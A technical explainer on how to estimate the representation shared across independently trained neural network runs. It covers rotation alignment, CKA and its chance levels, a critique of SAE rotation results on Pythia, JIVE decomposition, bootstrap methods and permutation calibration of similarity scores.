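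Trained networks show some agreement at the level of single neurons. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared three families of map on dozens of vision models. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which reviews this work, early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones even under the stricter maps, and permutation scores were meaningfully above chance.

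### Comparing runs without a map

Similarity matrices require no map between runs. If the entries are inner products between responses, the matrix is XᵀX, and any rotation Q cancels out: (QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX. In the two-neuron example, the responses to inputs 1 and 2 have an inner product of 3 in both runs, although no neuron's activity matches that of the same-numbered neuron in the other run.

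Lu and colleagues proved that two runs have equal similarity matrices if and only if their activity consists of orthogonal transformations of the same underlying signals. The similarity matrix determines a set of directions V over the inputs and their strengths Σ. Each run's activity therefore has the form U Σ Vᵀ, where the runs share Σ and V and can differ only in U. The shared signals are S = Σ Vᵀ, and each run's U maps them onto its neurons.

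The proposition concerns exact equality. When two matrices are merely similar, the score depends on how the researcher compares them. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

‖X_A X_Bᵀ‖² / (‖X_A X_Aᵀ‖ ‖X_B X_Bᵀ‖)

CKA uses the same matrix M as Procrustes but squares its singular values, which gives the strongest directions more weight. Suppose two runs share one signal of variance 9, and each also has a private signal of variance 1. A tenth of each run's variance is run-specific, but CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99.

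The choice of similarity measure also matters. Many studies correlate the responses to two inputs across neurons. Correlation subtracts each response's mean over neurons, a step that depends on the neurons' axes, so Mehrer and colleagues call their matrices only "largely invariant" to rotation. A similarity matrix can show how much two runs agree, but it has no values for individual neurons, so estimating the shared activity in each neuron requires a map.

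### How much a rotation explains

In 2018, Lu's group fitted the shared response model to 40 image classifiers, with ten simple convolutional networks and ten ResNet18s for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fitted the alignment on some unseen images and tested it on others. In the last hidden layer of the simple networks, the rotated common signals explained 91% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. They explained less in the early layers and in ResNet18. Lu and colleagues suggest that early layers and larger networks have more freedom to represent the same images differently.

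The last-layer figures may mostly reflect class structure that the runs share. By that layer, images of the same class cluster together, and the centres of ten clusters span at most nine dimensions after centring. Aligning those centres would explain much of the variance even if the runs arranged the images within each cluster differently. Mehrer's group found this pattern in their networks.

The 44% agreement that Mehrer and colleagues reported for their deepest layers is a squared correlation between distance matrices, so it isn't comparable with Lu's 91%. It also depends on the distance measure. Agreement was 44% with correlation distance, which ignores the overall strength of a response, but 74% for the same layer with Euclidean distance, which includes it. In a larger network, AlexNet, agreement fell to 62% in one late layer but was 84% in the next. Different seeds caused about as much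 disagreement as training on separate photographs of the same categories.

The two studies also reported opposite trends during training. Lu's group found that the aligned networks' similarity structure came closer to the structure within each network as training went on. Mehrer's group found that representations became less consistent across networks as accuracy improved. The measures differ enough that both could be right. For example, runs could converge in how they represent the classes, which dominate the variance, while diverging in how they represent individual images.

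### When the map fits noise

Even with more inputs than neurons, an alignment can make unrelated runs look similar on the inputs used to fit it. If each run has 512 neurons containing only independent noise, a general linear map fitted on 1,000 inputs explains about 51% of the variance on those inputs. On average, this fraction is roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. On new inputs, the same map has an explained variance of about −1, which is worse than predicting the mean.

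Rotations also overfit, though less. For noise of equal variance in every direction, a fitted rotation produces a correlation of about 0.85 × √(d/n), where d is the number of neurons and n is a much larger number of inputs. The correlation is about 0.27 with ten inputs per neuron and 0.08 with a hundred.

When there are fewer inputs than neurons, part of the rotation is arbitrary. After centring, 200 inputs span at most 199 dimensions, so in a layer of 512 neurons the data don't determine how to match at least 313 dimensions. Any activity that new inputs produce in those dimensions will be rotated arbitrarily. Reducing each run to its strongest few dozen directions before fitting avoids most of this problem.

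*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a careful design to compare different models. It fits a rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others that share no word stems with the first. For comparison, it also fits a rotation to shuffled pairs of concepts and a regularised linear map to the correct pairs.

Low-variance directions can make the rotation matrix misleading even when the fit looks excellent. A full rotation maps every direction in one run to a direction in the other, including directions in which the runs have nothing in common, which it matches by chance. These directions contain little of the variance, so they hardly affect the total variance explained. If 50 of 512 directions contain 99% of the variance, chance could determine most of the matrix. Rescaling all directions to equal variance after alignment would also give the chance matches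 as much weight as the real ones. To find the reliable directions, a researcher can fit the rotation separately on two halves of the inputs and check which directions both fits map to the same place.

### Rotations between nine language models

McCann (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026) tested rotation on nine runs of Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model with a residual stream of 512 numbers. The test used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few learned features, each with a fixed direction. The encoder computes each feature's strength from the activity, and the decoder adds up the feature directions, weighted by these strengths.

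McCann trained an SAE on one run and applied it to the others. Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for predicting the mean. Without alignment, average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and most averages were negative. After a Procrustes rotation, they were between 0.85 and 0.99. Rotation also helped in a tiny transformer trained to track brackets, restoring explained variance to at least 0.97.

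Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because an SAE can also reconstruct random noise that has the same mean and covariance as the real activity. When McCann gave the SAE such noise in the bracket model, explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same text in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's strengths in two runs rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation therefore recovers shared activity, but much of what the features respond to still differs.

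#### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann goes further and argues that the rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones, in which every orientation is equally likely. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann singles out this claim as needing scrutiny.

The relation between two runs should be close to uniform, because initial weights usually come from a distribution with no preferred direction, or nearly so. If training also treated all directions alike, rotating a run's initial weights would rotate its final activity in the same way, and the relation would be exactly uniform. Real training breaks this symmetry somewhat. Adam, a common optimizer, scales its updates separately for each coordinate, which gives some coordinates of trained transformers unusual statistics.

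McCann's tests are consistent with a uniformly random rotation but can't establish it. The first test measures the distance between the fitted rotation R and the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99. A random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about √(2 × 512) = 32. But the squared distance equals 2 × 512 − 2 × trace(R), so the test only shows that the diagonal of R sums to nearly zero. Many highly structured matrices also have this property. For example, a cyclic shift, which moves neuron 1's activity to neuron 2, neuron 2's to neuron 3, and so on, is at a distance of exactly 32 from the identity.

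The second test compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations and gives a p-value of 1.000. The cyclic shift would pass this test too, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle. McCann rules out simple reorderings by showing that R is far from every permutation, but the same shift in rotated axes is also far from every permutation and has the same eigenvalues. The p-value also assumes independent observations, whereas the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and so are spaced more evenly than independent samples. Independent samples of the sizes McCann used would typically differ by about 0.013 on the test's scale, but the observed difference was 0.0027.

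McCann fitted 56 rotations by comparing eight runs with the same ninth run at seven points in the network. Neighbouring points in a residual stream share much of their activity, so the rotations provide closer to eight independent observations than 56. R could also look random because the fit matched low-variance directions by chance. A single direction that stayed in place in every run would change the trace by only 1, even if it contained much of the variance, and the trace of a single random rotation normally varies by that much.

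Still, the method doesn't always return random-looking rotations. When McCann compared an early and a late checkpoint of the same run, the fitted rotation's distance from the identity was 16.8, roughly half the value for separate runs. This is one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests the fit can detect a common orientation when there is one.

#### The matching feature directions

One of McCann's results conflicts with the rotation account. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run and compared feature directions across runs without aligning the runs first. On average, a feature's best match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means identical directions. If the runs differ by a random rotation, a feature and its rotated counterpart should have a cosine similarity near zero, and the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would reach only about 0.16.

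An SAE's decoder has to reproduce the activity that its encoder reads, so if a run's activity is rotated, the directions of its features must rotate too. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders line up while the encoder reads from a rotated frame.

A more likely explanation is that the SAEs began from the same random weights, though McCann does not report whether they did. If so, their feature directions were identical before training, whatever the language models had learned. Two directions that start together and drift independently would have a cosine of 0.91 if each moved by about 17 degrees. With eight times as many features as dimensions, an SAE might reconstruct activity well without moving its directions much further than that.

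This has misled researchers before. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the reported stability of one kind of SAE to every copy starting from the same feature directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs trained on the same language model with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. SAEs for different language models probably don't agree much better. The comparison is imperfect because McCann used a type of SAE that Paulo and Belrose found more stable.

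Uncentred activity is another possible cause, since a large common mean makes all directions look alike. In Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.36 between cluster centres before subtracting the mean, and almost zero afterwards. This effect is too small to explain 0.91, and a large mean would affect comparisons between runs only if the runs' means pointed the same way.

Before alignment, the features' correlations were close to zero. If their directions really matched, which would make the rotation account wrong, the features should have responded to the same text even then. Two checks could settle the question. One is to retrain the SAEs from different random weights. The other is to apply the fitted rotation to one run's feature directions and compute the cosines again. The cosines should rise for features that the runs share up to a rotation, and fall to about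 0.16 for matches left over from a common starting point.

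## Estimating the shared and run-specific parts

After alignment, we can treat a neuron's activity in each run as a sum of two parts. For run i,

x_i = s + u_i

Here s is the shared component and u_i is the run-specific component, and both vary over the inputs. We subtract each run's mean and scale its activity to variance 1 over the inputs. Suppose for now that the network is deterministic, and that u_i is uncorrelated with s and with the other runs' run-specific components. The shared component has variance p, the shared fraction, so the run-specific component has variance 1 − p.

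### One neuron in several runs

The covariance between runs i and j has four terms:

Cov(x_i, x_j) = Var(s) + Cov(s, u_j) + Cov(u_i, s) + Cov(u_i, u_j)

The last three are zero, which leaves p. Each run has variance 1, so the expected cross-run correlation is also p, not p². A correlation of 0.5 means half of each run's variance is shared. But one run can predict only 25% of the variance in another, because the predicting run also contains its own run-specific activity.

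The obvious estimate of s is the mean of the N runs, which equals s plus the average of the u_i. The u_i are uncorrelated and each has variance 1 − p, so their average has variance (1 − p)/N. With p = 0.5 and ten runs, the mean has variance 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so about 9% of the variance in the estimate is still run-specific.

Researchers also correlate one run with the mean of the others. The two have only s in common, so their covariance is p. The single run has a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of the other N − 1 runs has a standard deviation of √(p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)). The correlation is therefore

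p / √(p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

For p = 0.5 and ten runs, this is 0.5/0.745, or 0.67. It is higher than p because averaging removes much of the run-specific activity from one side of the comparison. As the number of runs grows, it approaches √p, which is 0.71 here. Nastase and colleagues give 0.71 for this case in their brain-imaging tutorial, but the expected value for a study with ten people is 0.67.

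We can estimate a run's own component, u_i, by subtracting the N-run mean from its activity. That mean includes u_i/N, so the subtraction also removes part of u_i. With ten runs and p = 0.5, the residual has variance (1 − p)(N − 1)/N = 0.45 instead of 0.5. Subtracting the mean of the other nine runs gives a variance of 0.56, which is too high. Subtracting the N-run mean also makes the residuals of different runs correlate at −1/(N − 1), or −0.11 for ten runs, even if the run-specific components are uncorrelated.

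| Runs (p = 0.5) | Run-specific share of the mean's variance | One run against the mean of the others | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 4% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Limit | 0% | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the residual variance by N/(N − 1) corrects it to 0.5. Subtracting a tenth of this from the mean's variance gives a corrected value of 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5, which is exactly the average covariance over all pairs of runs.

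In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) used the same correction for a related problem. They retrained networks on many subsets of the training data, with several seeds per subset, and treated each output as an expected value for the subset plus a deviation due to the seed. The median ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2. In terms of p, the training subset accounted for about 23%, 84% and 72% of the variance in a single retraining's output.

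Seed variance that remains after averaging also weakens the average's correlation with other quantities. If λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance, the correlation observed after averaging R seeds is the true correlation times 1/√(1 + λ/R). For the image classifier, this factor is 0.77 with five seeds and 0.92 with twenty. For the shared component with p = 0.5 and ten runs, it is 0.95. Vary and colleagues found that estimating the seed variance from two seeds per subset and subtracting it left much less bias than averaging over twenty seeds.

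Without the correction, a factor that has no effect can appear to explain some of the variance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained four variants of an SAE with three seeds each and calculated how much of the variance in benchmark scores came from the variant. The paper notes that this share is above zero even for random numbers. If only the seed mattered, the averages of three seeds would have a third of the variance of single seeds, and the choice of variant would appear to explain about 25% of the total. A corrected estimate can be negative when the true value is near zero. It is best to keep negative values when averaging over neurons, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards.

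Nastase and colleagues recommend either applying Fisher's z-transformation to correlations before averaging them or taking the median. Neither method estimates the shared fraction p when the correlation really differs between pairs of runs. In the toy neuron from the first section, two runs correlate at either 0 or 1, and only the plain average gives the correct p of 0.5. The z-transformation fails because it is infinite at 1, and the median fails because it is usually 0 or 1.

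### Repeated presentations and noise

If the network is noisy, each presentation k of an input adds a third term:

x_ik = s + u_i + e_ik

Let p, q and n be the variances of the shared part, the run-specific part and the noise, which add up to 1. A run's responses to two presentations have s and u_i in common, so their correlation is p + q. Responses from different runs have only s in common, so their correlation is p. If the within-run correlation is 0.8 and the cross-run correlation is 0.5, then 50% of the variance is shared, 30% is run-specific and 20% is noise. With only one presentation per run, the run-specific part and the noise would be mixed in the residual, as with a single film viewing.

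Averaging K presentations reduces the noise variance to n/K, which raises the cross-run correlation. In this example, the correlation is 0.5 for single presentations and 0.59 for averages of four. As K increases, it approaches 0.625, which is p/(p + q), the shared fraction of the repeatable response. Both 0.5 and 0.625 are legitimate answers, so researchers need to state which one they report. Each run also needs its own random noise, because a noise sequence used in every run is effectively another input, and any common response to it will count as shared.

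### Many neurons at once

Estimating p for each neuron separately ignores how the neurons vary together. Suppose a layer has two neurons. In every run, the first computes t + w and the second computes t − w, where the signal t is the same in all runs and the signal w is specific to each run. Both signals have a variance of 0.5. Within a run, the two neurons are uncorrelated because the covariances from t (0.5) and w (−0.5) cancel. But the first neuron in run A has a covariance of 0.5 with the second neuron in run B, because they share only t.

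Brain imaging has a version of this measure, called intersubject functional correlation. Nastase and colleagues explain that breathing and head motion make regions within one brain fluctuate together for reasons unrelated to the film. Correlating one region in person A with a different region in person B removes these effects.

For a whole layer, let C be the matrix of covariances between every neuron in one run and every neuron in another, averaged over all ordered pairs of runs. Let W be the average covariance matrix within a run. Under the model, C estimates the covariance of the shared component. W includes both components, so W − C estimates the covariance of the run-specific one. The trace of C divided by the trace of W gives the shared fraction for the layer, with higher-variance neurons counting for more.

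The same matrices give the shared fraction of any weighted combination of neurons, which is wᵀCw / wᵀWw for weights w. In the two-neuron example, each neuron has a shared fraction of 0.5, but their sum is entirely shared and their difference is entirely run-specific. A researcher who searches for the most shared combination should measure its shared fraction on new inputs, because the search also picks up chance agreement.

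### Joint and individual variation explained

Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE) separates the two components without aligning neurons first. Statisticians introduced it in 2013 for several kinds of genetic measurement on the same samples. For neural networks, the inputs play the part of the samples. If X_i is run i's table of activity, with one row per neuron and one column per input, then

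X_i = J_i + I_i + E_i

Each row of J_i combines a few patterns over the inputs, and these patterns are shared by all runs. The rows of I_i combine patterns specific to run i, and E_i is noise. Unlike the shared response model, JIVE estimates the run-specific patterns explicitly.

Without further conditions, many different splits would fit the same data. Feng, Hannig and Marron (2015) prove in *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* that the split is unique if the joint patterns are the same in every run, the individual patterns are orthogonal to the joint ones, and no pattern belongs to the individual part of every run.

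The orthogonality condition is partly a convention. Suppose a run-specific pattern happens to correlate at 0.6 with a joint pattern over the chosen inputs. JIVE assigns 0.6², or 36%, of the run-specific pattern's variance to the joint part and the rest to the individual part. The correlation, and therefore the split, may change with other inputs even though the networks are the same.

The third condition rules out only patterns that occur in all runs, so a pattern in nine of ten runs counts as individual. Feng and colleagues saw this in four kinds of data on 616 breast tumours. Three kinds shared a second pattern, but the gene-mutation data did not, so the method dropped the pattern from the joint part. Newer variants let subsets of the data share patterns, which is useful when runs learn several distinct solutions.

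Their method has three steps:

1. Apply a singular value decomposition to each run and keep its strongest patterns.
2. Compare the spaces that these patterns span, and find the directions that nearly coincide in all runs. These are the joint patterns.
3. Project each run's activity onto the joint patterns to get J_i. The strongest patterns in what remains give I_i.

Feng and colleagues tested this on two artificial data sets that shared one joint pattern but differed greatly in scale. Step 1 kept two patterns from the first set and three from the second. The closest pair of directions was 11 degrees apart and the next pair 47 degrees. Noise could produce an angle of up to about 31 degrees, so the method correctly found one joint pattern. The original 2013 algorithm found two joint patterns, one of which belonged only to the first data set.

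#### Choosing the ranks

The researcher has to choose how many patterns to keep in step 1 and how many to call joint in step 2. Keeping too few loses weak shared patterns, while keeping too many can create spurious overlap. For example, two runs with 512 neurons each, shown 1,000 inputs, can each span 512 of 1,000 dimensions. These two spaces must have at least 24 dimensions in common, even if the activity is pure noise. Using more inputs or keeping fewer patterns avoids this.

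Wang and Li (2020), in *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings*, list three methods for estimating the number of joint patterns: a permutation test, a statistical criterion that penalises extra patterns, and the kind of angle bound that Feng and colleagues used. They chose the bound because the permutation test was too slow for a large vocabulary.

Wang and Li applied JIVE to word embeddings, which are trained tables that give each word a list of numbers. Two word2vec embeddings, one trained on news and the other on tweets, had 191 joint dimensions, which accounted for 82% of the variance in the first and 73% in the second. When they compared two GloVe embeddings with 50 and 200 dimensions, the smaller was 99.8% joint and the larger only 61%. The joint share can differ greatly between the two networks being compared, and a single figure for the pair wouldn't show this. These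 embeddings differed in training data or size as well as seed, so the figures don't measure variation between seeds.

#### When more runs stop helping

*Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE* (Yang and Ma, 2025) analyses how this method's accuracy depends on the number of data sets, K. The error falls in proportion to 1/√K when the signal is strong relative to the noise, but when the signal is weak, part of the error remains however large K is. Estimation is harder when the individual patterns resemble one another. A deterministic network has no noise, but the weak patterns that step 1 discards can have a similar effect. The theory assumes independent random noise, so it is only a rough guide to deterministic networks.

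Yang and Ma also show why a simpler method fails. This method stacks the activity of all runs into one table and takes the strongest patterns as shared. If the same neurons carry both shared and run-specific patterns, the strongest pattern in the table can be a mixture of the two. In their example with two data sets and no noise, each data set's own pattern is about three quarters as strong as the shared one, and the estimate of the shared pattern is about 20 degrees off. Averaging over many runs would reduce this error if the run-specific patterns were unrelated, but with a few runs it can be large.

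### How uncertain the estimate is

Ten runs give 45 cross-run correlations, which are not independent because each run appears in nine of them. Treating them as independent gives an interval that is too narrow. Nastase and colleagues warn that resampling pairs also produces too many false positives.

The bootstrap should resample whole runs. Each repetition draws ten runs at random with replacement and recomputes the shared fraction. The spread of the results over several thousand repetitions indicates the uncertainty due to the choice of runs. Most draws contain some run more than once, and a run correlates perfectly with its own copy, so the calculation has to leave out such pairs. They make up a tenth of all pairs on average, and keeping them would raise an estimate of 0.5 to 0.55.

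If the conclusion is meant to cover new inputs, the bootstrap also needs to resample inputs, keeping related ones, such as words from one document, together. For similarity matrices, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the entries that compare an input with a copy of itself. The inputs used to fit the alignment should be set apart before any resampling, or copies of the same input could end up on both sides of the split.

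Resampling only runs or only test items can lead to a different conclusion than resampling both. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to reduce gender bias in language models, with 25 runs of each. One continued the training of existing models on text with swapped gender pronouns, and the other trained new models on such text from scratch. The paper measured the correlation between each model's pronoun choices and the real gender balance of 60 occupations. Training from scratch reduced this correlation by 0.064 more than continued training did. Resampling only runs, which treats those 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, gave a p-value of 0.005 for this difference. Resampling only occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132.

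*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof from 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for a table whose rows and columns are both random samples. Resampling rows and columns separately usually overestimates the variance slightly. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that this approach still works when the table has many missing entries and the variances are unequal.

Schütt and colleagues worked out where the excess comes from. The true variance is the sum of one part due to runs, one due to inputs, and one due to particular combinations of the two, which also includes measurement noise. Resampling runs and inputs together counts the third part three times, so if each part equals 1, the bootstrap gives 5 instead of the true 3. Resampling runs alone gives 2, and so does resampling inputs alone. Doubling the sum of these two variances and subtracting the joint bootstrap's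 variance recovers the true value, 2 × (2 + 2) − 5 = 3.

The excess is small for a score averaged over many inputs. With ten runs and 1,000 inputs, averaging divides the variance from particular run-input combinations by 10,000 but the variance between runs by only ten. The correction matters more when there are few inputs and most of the variation comes from those combinations.

The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of runs. Three runs allow only ten distinct resamples, and three of those contain a single run repeated three times, so they have no usable pairs. With so few runs, reporting all three pairwise correlations is more informative.

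### What the model assumes

The formulas depend on six assumptions, and violating any of them can change the estimated shared fraction.

The first assumption is that the two components add. One run may respond in proportion to a signal while another levels off at high values. The two runs carry much the same information, but in this model the difference in shape falls into the run-specific component. The size of that component may also depend on the input. If runs share 90% of their variance on half of the inputs and 10% on the other half, the overall figure of 50% describes neither half. Plotting each run against the mean of the others can reveal both problems. A difference in shape appears as a curve, and a dependence on the input appears as uneven scatter. Estimating p separately for different kinds of input is another check.

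The model also treats runs as exchangeable, meaning they are all random draws from one population. Suppose five runs learn one solution and five learn another, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between groups. The average over the 45 pairs is 0.46, although no pair has a correlation near that value. The full table of correlations between runs shows such groups, as well as single outliers.

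The estimate assumes that run-specific components are uncorrelated across runs. If they correlate at c, the expected cross-run correlation is p + c(1 − p), so with p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the estimate of p becomes 0.6. Adding more runs of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error, because the part common to the runs never averages out. That part can't be distinguished from s using the activity of these runs alone. The remedy is to train additional runs without the suspected common cause, such as a fixed data order, and compare them with the original runs. If the correlation between the two groups drops to 0.5, the suspected cause was responsible for the excess.

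Each run-specific component must also be uncorrelated with s. This assumption fails if a run amplifies or weakens the shared signal. Regressing each run on the mean of the others, before rescaling the activity, can reveal this. With p = 0.5 and ten runs, the expected slope is 0.9. A run whose own component has a covariance of 0.1 with s would have a slope of about 1.08. If every run amplified the signal equally, the amplification would be part of s.

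The runs should have similar scales because those with larger activity dominate the mean. If one of ten runs has ten times the amplitude of the others, the run-specific share of the mean's variance rises from 9% to 23%. Comparing the runs' variances reveals the imbalance, and dividing each run by its own overall standard deviation corrects it. Standardising every neuron separately gives nearly silent neurons as much weight as active ones. Any standardisation also removes real differences in strength, so results are worth reporting with and without it.

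Finally, the alignment must be correct. If two equally strong, uncorrelated signals remain misaligned by 30 degrees, a true shared fraction of 0.5 appears as 0.43. An alignment that is too flexible can make the estimate too high. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained a small network on twelve artificial data sets whose class arrangements had a known agreement of 0.30. The agreement measured in the network's activity was 0.46 before alignment and 0.84 after a flexible alignment that gave every data set the same covariance. Measuring on data held out from training did not prevent this error. A stronger check is to simulate runs with a known shared fraction, rotate each one at random, and apply the entire analysis to see whether it recovers that fraction.

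### Dividing by a reliability ceiling

Noise limits how well two measurements can agree, so researchers often divide the observed agreement by an estimate of this limit, called a reliability ceiling or noise ceiling. In the earlier example with noise, the ceiling is the within-run correlation of 0.8. Dividing the observed agreement of 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.625, the shared fraction of the repeatable response. This works well if the estimated ceiling is accurate and the ceiling stays the same across the conditions being compared.

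Comparing agreement with its ceiling can mislead when the ceiling changes. Notaro and colleagues analysed existing recordings of brain activity from 19 people who imagined movements, and trained a network on them with a penalty for dissimilarity between people. They measured agreement as the average correlation between two people's similarity matrices, and the ceiling as the correlation between one person's matrix and the average of the others' matrices.

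| | No similarity penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| Ceiling | 0.326 | 0.252 |
| Ceiling minus agreement | 0.173 | 0.116 |
| Agreement divided by ceiling | 47% | 54% |

Agreement fell slightly and the ceiling fell more, so the gap narrowed and the ratio rose, which would normally suggest that people's activity had become more alike. Each figure is an average over three seeds that varied widely, so the fall in agreement is uncertain, but there was no sign of an increase. In the artificial data with a true agreement of 0.30, the flexible alignment also narrowed the gap, but because the inflated agreement rose faster than the ceiling. A low ceiling can also make the ratio meaningless, as in one public data set with four imagined movements, where the estimated ceiling was −0.05.

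A deterministic network has a within-run correlation of 1, so no noise correction is needed. Researchers might still use the other kind of ceiling, the correlation between each run and the mean of the others. For these networks, that value depends only on p and the number of runs, so it adds no information about reliability. With ten runs, the gap between this ceiling and the cross-run correlation is 0.17 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.2, so the gap alone can't distinguish runs that share half of their variance from runs that share a fifth.

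## Setting the chance level

A similarity score between two runs is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated runs would score. On 1,001 inputs, two layers of 512 neurons with unrelated activity have a centred kernel alignment (CKA) of about 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three common sources of false agreement are layers with many dimensions, a search for the best-matching pair of layers, and inputs that resemble one another. Shuffling one run's inputs corrects for the first two, but the third needs a separate correction.

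### Wide layers and few inputs

Suppose run A's layer has d_x neurons and run B's has d_y. Within each run the activity is whitened, meaning that the neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and nothing in run A is related to anything in run B. Let C be the matrix of covariances between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, estimated from n inputs. The true covariances are all zero, but each estimate misses zero by a little, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). C has d_x d_y entries, so

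E‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this formula and calls its effect the width confounder. With 512 neurons per run and 1,001 inputs, the expected total is 512²/1,000, or about 262. CKA divides this total by the size of each run's own covariance matrix. The squared variances on that matrix's diagonal contribute 512, and estimation errors add about 262. Unrelated runs therefore have a CKA of about 262/(512 + 262) = 0.34. With 10,001 inputs, the CKA falls to 0.05. With 1,001 inputs and 4,096 neurons, it is 0.80.

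Width also inflates CKA when the two runs do agree. If they shared half of their variance, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs but about 0.50 with 1,001. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA in this setting approaches 1 as the layers widen, however little the runs share.

Real layers are not whitened. A few directions usually hold most of the variance, so the number of neurons overstates the problem. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all possible shuffles of the inputs:

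√(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. It is the square of the sum of the variances along a layer's principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If 50 equally strong directions hold 99% of the variance in a layer of 512 neurons, PR is about 51 and the chance level with 1,001 inputs is 0.05. Because effective dimension can change from layer to layer, CKA may rise or fall with depth only because the chance level changes.

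The expected correlation between a fixed pair of neurons from unrelated runs is zero. Debiased CKA, which corrects the formula for the number of inputs, also has an expected value of zero. Neighbour overlap is the average fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that the runs share. With n inputs, its chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of layer width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

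Neighbour overlap still depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues measured it between vision and language models with k fixed at 10. As the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose relative to chance, from about twice the chance level to 14 times. The overlap between runs of a Pythia language model with different seeds hardly changed with the size of the test set.

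### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers who compare different architectures often don't know which layers correspond. Many score every pair of layers and report the highest value, which will exceed the average even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ and σ describe the scores of unrelated pairs and C is a constant. Suppose such scores average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and are independent and roughly normal. The best of four pairs then averages 0.07. The best of 144 pairs, from two networks with 12 layers each, averages 0.10, and the best of 2,304, from two networks with 48 layers each, averages 0.12. Adjacent layers have similar activity, so the inflation in real networks is smaller.

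The problem is worse when layers have different chance levels, because the maximum tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension. In all four language model families Shi's group examined, the chance level of the maximum followed the largest chance level among the layer pairs.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score. Runs that use the same recipe have corresponding layers, so a researcher can avoid the search by deciding in advance to compare, for example, layer 6 with layer 6. Choosing the best of several alignment methods after seeing the results inflates the score in the same way.

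### Shuffling the inputs

Permutation calibration measures the chance level directly. It works for any similarity measure and proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the final statistic with the inputs correctly paired. This is the number that the paper will report, after any alignment, choice of layers and averaging.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in run B, so that run A's response to photograph 1 might be paired with run B's response to photograph 730. Use the same shuffle for every layer of run B.
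3. Recompute the final statistic from the start, including the fitting of any alignment and the choice of the best layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Pool the observed score with the shuffled scores and sort them. For a 5% error rate and K shuffles, the critical value τ is the score at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
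6. Rescale the observed score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace a negative result with 0.

The rescaled score is 0 at or below the critical value and 1 for perfect agreement. In the example of two runs that share half of their variance, the observed CKA is 0.504 and the critical value is about 0.340. The rescaled score is 0.164/0.660, or 0.25, which is the value that unlimited inputs would give. The match is this close because the two runs spread their variance over directions in the same way. It may be less close for runs that spread their variance differently.

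The K shuffles also give a p-value of (b + 1)/(K + 1), where b is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed score. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than about 0.005.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Gröger's group simulated unrelated networks with between 2 and 128 layers and found that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum gave inflated scores. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the inflation. If an alignment is fitted on one set of inputs and tested on another, the shuffle should stay within each set, and the alignment needs to be refitted after each shuffle. For an average over ten runs, each run needs its own independent shuffle.

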